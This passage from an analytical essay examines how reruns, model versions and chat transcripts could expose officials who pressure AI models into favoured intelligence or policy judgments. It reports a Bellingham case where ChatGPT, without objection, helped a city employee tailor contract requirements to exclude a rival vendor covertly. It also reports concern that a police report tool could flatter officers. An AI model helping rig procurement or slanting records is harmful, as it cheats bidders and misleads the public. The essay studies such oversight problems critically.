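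Five weeks after the second test, GPT-4.1 gave much the same results, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates had grown from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, though the model's name had not changed. Facchini also found that providers give between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. By the time of an investigation like the Pentagon inspector general's, which came years after the 2002 briefings, the model might no longer be available to rerun. It would be safer to run the question as soon as the official submits the assessment, and store the answers.

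Customers have trouble confirming which model is answering them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety evaluation. A fixed seed doesn't help, because it controls only the random sampling within one version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

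Open models can also change when someone else runs them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, over more than four months, of 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses where companies serve models. The checks detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models.

Permanent versions are feasible, though. Abraham and Bucknall cite Replicate, a hosting company that labels each version with a fingerprint calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. An agency could do the same on its own machines and require its vendors by contract to preserve the versions they retire.

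The evidence can change too. If the model searched a database while drafting, a rerun six months later may find newer reports and miss ones that have since been withdrawn. The agency would have to save what each search returned and supply the saved results to every rerun. Otherwise, the reviewer couldn't tell whether a different answer came from removing the pressure or from the change in evidence.

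### Consistent answers that are wrong

Reruns of one model can all share the same mistake, so when 38 of 40 disagree with the submitted answer, they are weaker evidence against it than 38 independent judgments would be. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected by asking models each question 50 times. On hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and those consistent answers were wrong 48 percent of the time. On 28 percent of the questions, it was consistently wrong for every person who tested it.

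GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and a newer one would get more of these questions right. However, a smaller check on three Claude models found that they also answered consistently but made many errors. They made some of the same errors as the GPT models, so rerunning the question on another company's model wouldn't catch all of them. Part of the consistency on these questions also came from the order of the options, so a reviewer who offers the model a list of probability terms should shuffle the list between runs.

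The gene-selection experiment in *When Stability Fails* shows that a model's answers can be consistent and still very inaccurate. Some of the models' stable lists had no gene in common with the list from a standard statistical method.

Consistency is some evidence that an answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that AI agents were right on 82 to 87 percent of tasks where they took nearly the same steps each time, and on 41 to 65 percent of tasks where their steps varied more. Much of this gap exists because agents tend to be both consistent and right on easy tasks. Questions that reach an intelligence agency tend to be hard, and on hard tasks with consistent steps, the scoring marked 52 of 61 results wrong. Even after allowing for correct answers in unexpected wording, most of the 61 were wrong.

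So the two unusual answers about the gang may be right. A low count is a good reason for the reviewer to ask the official how the answer came about, but not to replace it with the majority answer.

### Wording, tuning and access

The official and the reviewer may disagree about which wording is neutral. The official could have a fair complaint about the reviewer's question, because a change of wording can shift a model's answers a lot. Before the first run, they could agree on several wordings, including one from the official's office, and then report the results for each. Readers of the assessment need to know if "likely" appears in 5 percent of runs with three of the wordings and in 90 percent with the official's.

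Rerunning the question won't expose a bias that affects every run, however the question is worded. Facchini found a preference for elite graduates in all 16 rounds of testing, across models from five companies. If an investment recommendation reflected that preference, clean reruns would produce the same recommendation. Reruns would also give the wanted answer if an agency's leaders had already retuned the model to give it. The reviewer would then need an earlier version or another developer's model for comparison.

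Someone independent must also have access to the model and a reason to run the test. Contracts can be an obstacle for outside researchers. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either outright or through rules against competing products, which could apply to benchmarking.

An agency's ombudsman could rerun a question after a complaint, but models don't file complaints, and when an official uses a model privately, there may be no analyst to file one either. Rerunning a random sample of assessments would not depend on complaints, and could be part of the product evaluations that Directive 203 already requires.

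### A second team with the same file

The nearest human equivalent is to give the file to a second team of analysts who haven't heard from the official. This takes much longer and produces one answer instead of 40. If the two teams disagree, the reason may be pressure on the first team or a difference in experience or temperament. The second team may also know what the official wants without being told. By 2003, few American analysts could have taken up the question of Iraq and al-Qaeda without knowing which answer the White House preferred.

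However, a new team of human analysts is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes than a second copy of a model is to repeat the first copy's. People can call the officer who collected a report, or notice that the file is missing something it should contain. If the official's staff chose the reports, every clean rerun of the model will rely on the same selection, while an experienced analyst might ask where the rest are.

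A second team is less independent if its members are chosen through a biased process, which was the Senate committee's complaint about Team B's panel on Soviet objectives. An official could control the result of a "clean" rerun in much the same way by choosing the model, the file and the wording.

An agency could use both checks, rerunning the question for hundreds of assessments and reserving second teams, which are too expensive to use that often, for a few. When the count is as low as two in 40 on an important question, the agency could ask a few analysts who know nothing of the dispute to read the file. They could then compare the reasoning in the two unusual answers with that in the other 38.

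## Transcripts as evidence of pressure

A transcript of the conversation can often show how an official got a submitted answer, whereas a clean rerun can show only that the answer is unusual. Officials usually pressure human analysts by talking to them, in a corridor or on the telephone. We know what Robert Komer told George Carver over dinner in Saigon only because George Allen described it later. Emails exposed the pressure over the Tren de Aragua assessment, but a more careful official would have telephoned instead of writing. An official can pressure a model only through text in the conversation, and the software can store all of it.

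### What a full log would show

Suppose an official circulates a memo quoting an AI assessment that a foreign government "likely" directs a criminal gang. A reviewer checks the log and finds that the official asked the question five times in an hour. The model answered "very unlikely" in the first three conversations. In the fourth, the official began by saying that local officials ignore the gang's crimes, and the model answered "unlikely." In the fifth, the official also asserted that the government tolerates the gang and asked for a one-line answer, and the model answered "likely." The reviewer can see which wording changed the answer and that the official supplied no new report.

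The answers the official discarded are valuable evidence. In the earlier example, a model answers "yes" in 80 percent of runs when a claim is true and in 10 percent when it is false, and a reader initially gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true. An official runs the question five times and gets one "yes."

| What the reader knows | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| There was a "yes," apparently from a single run | 67% |
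| The official ran it five times and would pass on any "yes" | 38% |
| The five answers were one "yes" and four "no" | Under 1% |

These figures assume independent runs, so the real drop would be smaller. But a reader who sees all five answers still learns much more than one who knows only how many attempts there were.

A log has to include regenerated replies and the old versions of edited messages, or several attempts will look like one. It must also include whatever a reviewer would need for a clean rerun and any notes from memory. It should record which answer went into which document.

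Even a log like that can't capture a telephone call. If an official pressures an analyst by phone and the analyst passes that pressure on to the model, the transcript will make the analyst look like the source.

### Transcripts that have come out

In March 2025, after a Freedom of Information request from *New Scientist*, the British government released the questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT in his official role. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) lists seven questions with their answers. Kyle asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The department had refused a request in January for his full history, but answered a narrower one covering only his work as a minister. In City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI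 and podcasts*, a data expert says the release surprised him and could set a precedent across government.

Nothing in Kyle's list of questions looks like pressure, though he did ask "What does digital inclusion mean?" and, next on the list, "What's the definition of digital inclusion?" He may have wanted a shorter answer or forgotten that he had already asked. The release doesn't give times or show where one conversation ended and another began, so a reader can't tell whether he asked again right away or weeks later.

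A more serious case comes from Bellingham, Washington. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes messages from early 2025 in which a city employee preparing to buy billing software asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor" a company called VertexOne over a rival. The employee later told it to tailor a requirement to exclude the rival "without explicitly saying so." ChatGPT never objected, and its wording went unchanged into the city's list of requirements. VertexOne won a $2.7 million contract with a bid about $1 million higher than the rival's.

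Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud, told KNKX that intent is usually hard to prove in such cases and that whistleblowers usually expose them. Here, reporters could compare the chat with the finished document, and found that at least 16 of its 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text word for word. The comparison doesn't establish that those requirements decided the contract, because the staff already preferred VertexOne before bidding opened. The mayor said there was more context than the messages showed. The city began an independent investigation only after reporters asked about the messages in December, six months after the mayor approved the contract.

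A lawsuit revealed another government prompt in March 2026. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to help decide which humanities grants to cancel. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, published testimony and documents the government's side had to hand over. According to Newswav's *DOGE bros exposed*, the prompt included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no, with a reason, in under 120 characters. The words "at all" make a "yes" much easier to get. Someone told only that ChatGPT had linked a grant to diversity programs would not know the question was worded that way.

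Other requests produce no transcripts. When someone asked for Scottish ministers' AI transcripts, the Scottish Government replied that it had none because ministers had confirmed they didn't use such tools for government business. That answer relies on the ministers' word, which the government could have checked if it had kept a central log.

Bellingham's messages came from a wider release of chat logs by cities in Washington State. Employees may have supplied some of those logs themselves. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that some logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, probably after hearing of the reporters' request. Employees who compile their own logs can leave out conversations. Seattle's policy reduces that risk by approving only AI tools that let the city retrieve and export all prompts and outputs,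 according to MRSC, which published the text.

### Which chats an agency must keep

American agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. This restriction covers an AI conversation only if it counts as a record. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo the National Archives sent to agencies in August 2026, states that using AI doesn't by itself create a record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or putting it into the agency's own systems.

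Prompts are likely to be records if an agency saves them in its system and employees circulate them or use them for official business. Answers that nobody acts on, "such as AI research results that are never used," are likely not to be records. This rule is sensible for most office work because it avoids storing idle questions. But if an official got five answers and used only the one that suited them, the agency would probably have to keep that answer and could delete the rest.

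Other parts of the memo leave similar gaps:

- Some products let users switch their own history on or off. A history that an employee keeps only for convenience is likely a personal file.
- A conversation stored only by an outside company isn't necessarily one that the agency has "received."
- A draft that does count as a record may be an "intermediary" one, which the agency can destroy once it has produced the next version.

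An agency can also log everything its employees do with AI. If it later uses part of that log in an investigation, that part becomes a record. Until then, the memo doesn't require the agency to keep it.

Agencies can set stricter rules for themselves. In an example from the National Archives, an agency whose staff use AI to search files for a freedom-of-information request may require them to save the prompts, in case it has to describe the search in a sworn statement. An intelligence agency could also require staff to save the prompts behind an assessment, including the unsuccessful ones, because they document how it reached the judgment. The Army had already gone further in one respect in August 2025, when it told the owners of AI systems to capture the records those systems generate and to account for interactions with them, including prompts, according to a copy of the guidance (U.S.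 Army, 2025).

Australia's rules resemble the American ones. National Archives of Australia (2026) tells agencies they needn't keep every prompt or chat log and can generally destroy minor drafts and unused research, but they must keep prompts needed to understand an important record. A strict reader could argue that an assessment chosen from 20 attempts can be understood only alongside the other 19, but an official in a hurry is unlikely to read the rule that way.

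British freedom-of-information law instead applies to whatever material the authority still holds. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says the law covers both the prompts and the output when staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps old conversations, the authority must search them when a request covers them. The ICO also wants official material moved into the authority's own system, with a set retention period. People can therefore request discarded answers for as long as the tool keeps them, though an authority might choose a tool that keeps very little.

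### Who controls the log and who reads it

Little is public about how intelligence agencies store their analysts' conversations with AI. If an agency runs a model on its own classified network, it will normally hold the logs too, and its leaders, whom the logs might embarrass, can decide how long to keep them. Reporters could not get the logs through a request like the one in Bellingham, because freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified material. The likely readers would be the agency's ombudsman, its inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress.

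Engineers can make a stored log hard to alter unnoticed. The software calculates a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so deleting the third of five attempts, or changing a word in it, changes every fingerprint that follows. An administrator with full control could recalculate them all, so the agency would have to send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the chain of command every day. Even then, the fingerprints can't reveal a conversation that the software never recorded.

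Somebody also has to read the transcript. Suppose a reviewer examines the logs behind a random 5 percent of assessments. An official who searches for an answer on one assessment has a 5 percent chance of being reviewed, and one who does it on ten has about a 40 percent chance of being reviewed at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That might restrain a habitual offender, but probably not an official who cares a lot about a single judgment. Software could instead scan every log for clusters of similar questions and pass those to a reviewer, who would have to rule out the innocent ones, such as Kyle's two questions about digital inclusion.

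### Draft One and police reports

Axon, a body camera company, sells police departments Draft One, an AI product that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Its early design kept very little evidence of how it was used. In *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, Laperruque (2026) worries that such tools could learn to describe encounters in ways that flatter the police, for instance by making a use of force sound justified. He adds that Axon designed Draft One to avoid tracking which parts of a report officers edit, which leaves no way to audit its errors.

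Evidence from 2025 gives good support to the claim about tracking. EFF, a digital-rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals and found that the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If an officer generated several drafts, nobody could compare them afterward. An Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that the company didn't store the original "by design," because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

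Axon had changed Draft One by the time Laperruque wrote in August 2026. A California law, SB 524, requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, according to the California Senate. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, Police1 reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a new option to keep original drafts, which Axon offers to help agencies comply with such laws. The table compares what the guide describes with what an auditor would want.

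| What an auditor would want | What Draft One keeps |
|---|---|
| Each request for a draft | Yes, with the user's name, the type of incident and the level of charges |
| Details the officer typed or narrated for the AI | Only the fact that the officer provided some |
| The AI's original draft | Only if the agency turns the option on |
| The officer's successive edits | No |

So Laperruque's description still fits an agency that leaves the option off, which is the default. An agency that turns it on can compare the original draft with the submitted report to see what changed overall, but not in what order. It can also list all of its officers' Draft One activity, which EFF had found impossible a year earlier.

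The log of requests can reveal a simple kind of rewording. Some departments block Draft One for certain incidents, such as those involving a felony charge. Axon points out that if an officer hits the block and then changes the incident type to get a draft, both steps appear in the audit trail. The more important gap, in the second row of the table, is that the log omits details an officer adds to a draft. An officer who dislikes a draft can have the AI work wrong or slanted details into the narrative, and the log won't contain the officer's words.

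Axon can sometimes see more than its customers do. EFF found that when a Colorado police department struggled to find its own Draft One reports in 2024, the company exported a list from its internal tracking. Axon (2025) also describes a program in which a language model compares Draft One's text with the reports officers finally submit, so the comparison was technically possible before the law required drafts to be kept. A buyer who wants a full log can probably get one, but the harder problem is that the buyer may prefer not to have it.

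### Proposals for intelligence agencies

Similar suggestions have come from inside the American intelligence community. In June 2026 a professor at the National Intelligence University, a government institution, argued that existing tradecraft rules don't explain how to audit AI's influence on a judgment. She proposed that analysts mark which parts of an assessment came from AI and describe the prompts that produced them. Under her proposal, agencies would also keep audit logs, add steps for checking AI-derived judgments, and review cases where those judgments led to mistakes.

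Describing the prompts would help against a leading question, since readers of the gang assessment could see that the official had asserted that the government tolerated the gang before asking. It would help less against repeated tries, because unless the rule covered every attempt, an analyst could truthfully describe the prompt that produced the submitted answer and omit 19 others. The audit logs would show the omitted prompts, but the proposal has reviewers look for the causes of mistakes, so they would miss any pressured judgment that events never proved wrong. These recommendations mainly address AI's errors and its effect on analysts' thinking, rather than politicization.

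### Ways around a log

A log covers only the systems that feed into it. An official could try different wordings on a personal chatbot account and give the agency's model only the one that worked, so the agency's log would contain a single neutral-looking question. Secrecy rules limit this, because nobody may lawfully paste classified reports into a consumer chatbot, and a wording that works without the reports may fail with them. But an official can still learn a good deal about which wordings work from a general question about gangs and governments.

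An office could also divide the attempts among several people so no single user's history looks unusual. Reviewers could counter this by grouping questions by subject instead of by user. Each extra person is also a potential witness, as the Pentagon staff were after the Iraq briefings.

If logging works, some officials will go back to the phone and press the analyst who runs the model. The agency would still gain, because those officials would again have to persuade a person.

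### Hard questions on the record

Logging could also discourage questions that officials ought to ask. An official who knows that an investigator may later count every "are you sure?" might accept a weak assessment without challenge. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*, a copy of an essay by the journalism scholar Tom Felle, asks whether a politician who drafts ideas with AI is having a private thought or making a public record. Felle favors disclosure when the prompts shape policy. People type to chatbots as if nobody else will read the conversation. OPB reports that one Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT how to persuade the city to fund climate action, and that other Washington officials used it to write applications for new jobs.

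No study in this literature has measured whether logging deters officials from asking good questions or bad ones. It seems most likely to deter good questions if the transcripts might appear in a newspaper. An official has less to fear from asking a clumsy or ignorant question if only an ombudsman can open the transcripts, and only for a stated reason. An agency could also have its software print the number of attempts on the assessment itself. Readers would then know whether they had the first answer or the twentieth, without seeing what the official typed.

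A transcript can protect an official too. Investigators who asked whether officials had pressed analysts over Iraq had to rely largely on participants' memories. With a log, investigators could check whether an official had offered new evidence or only repeated that the answer was wrong. People could still disagree about cases in between, such as an official who raises a fair point on the second attempt and adds nothing on the next six.
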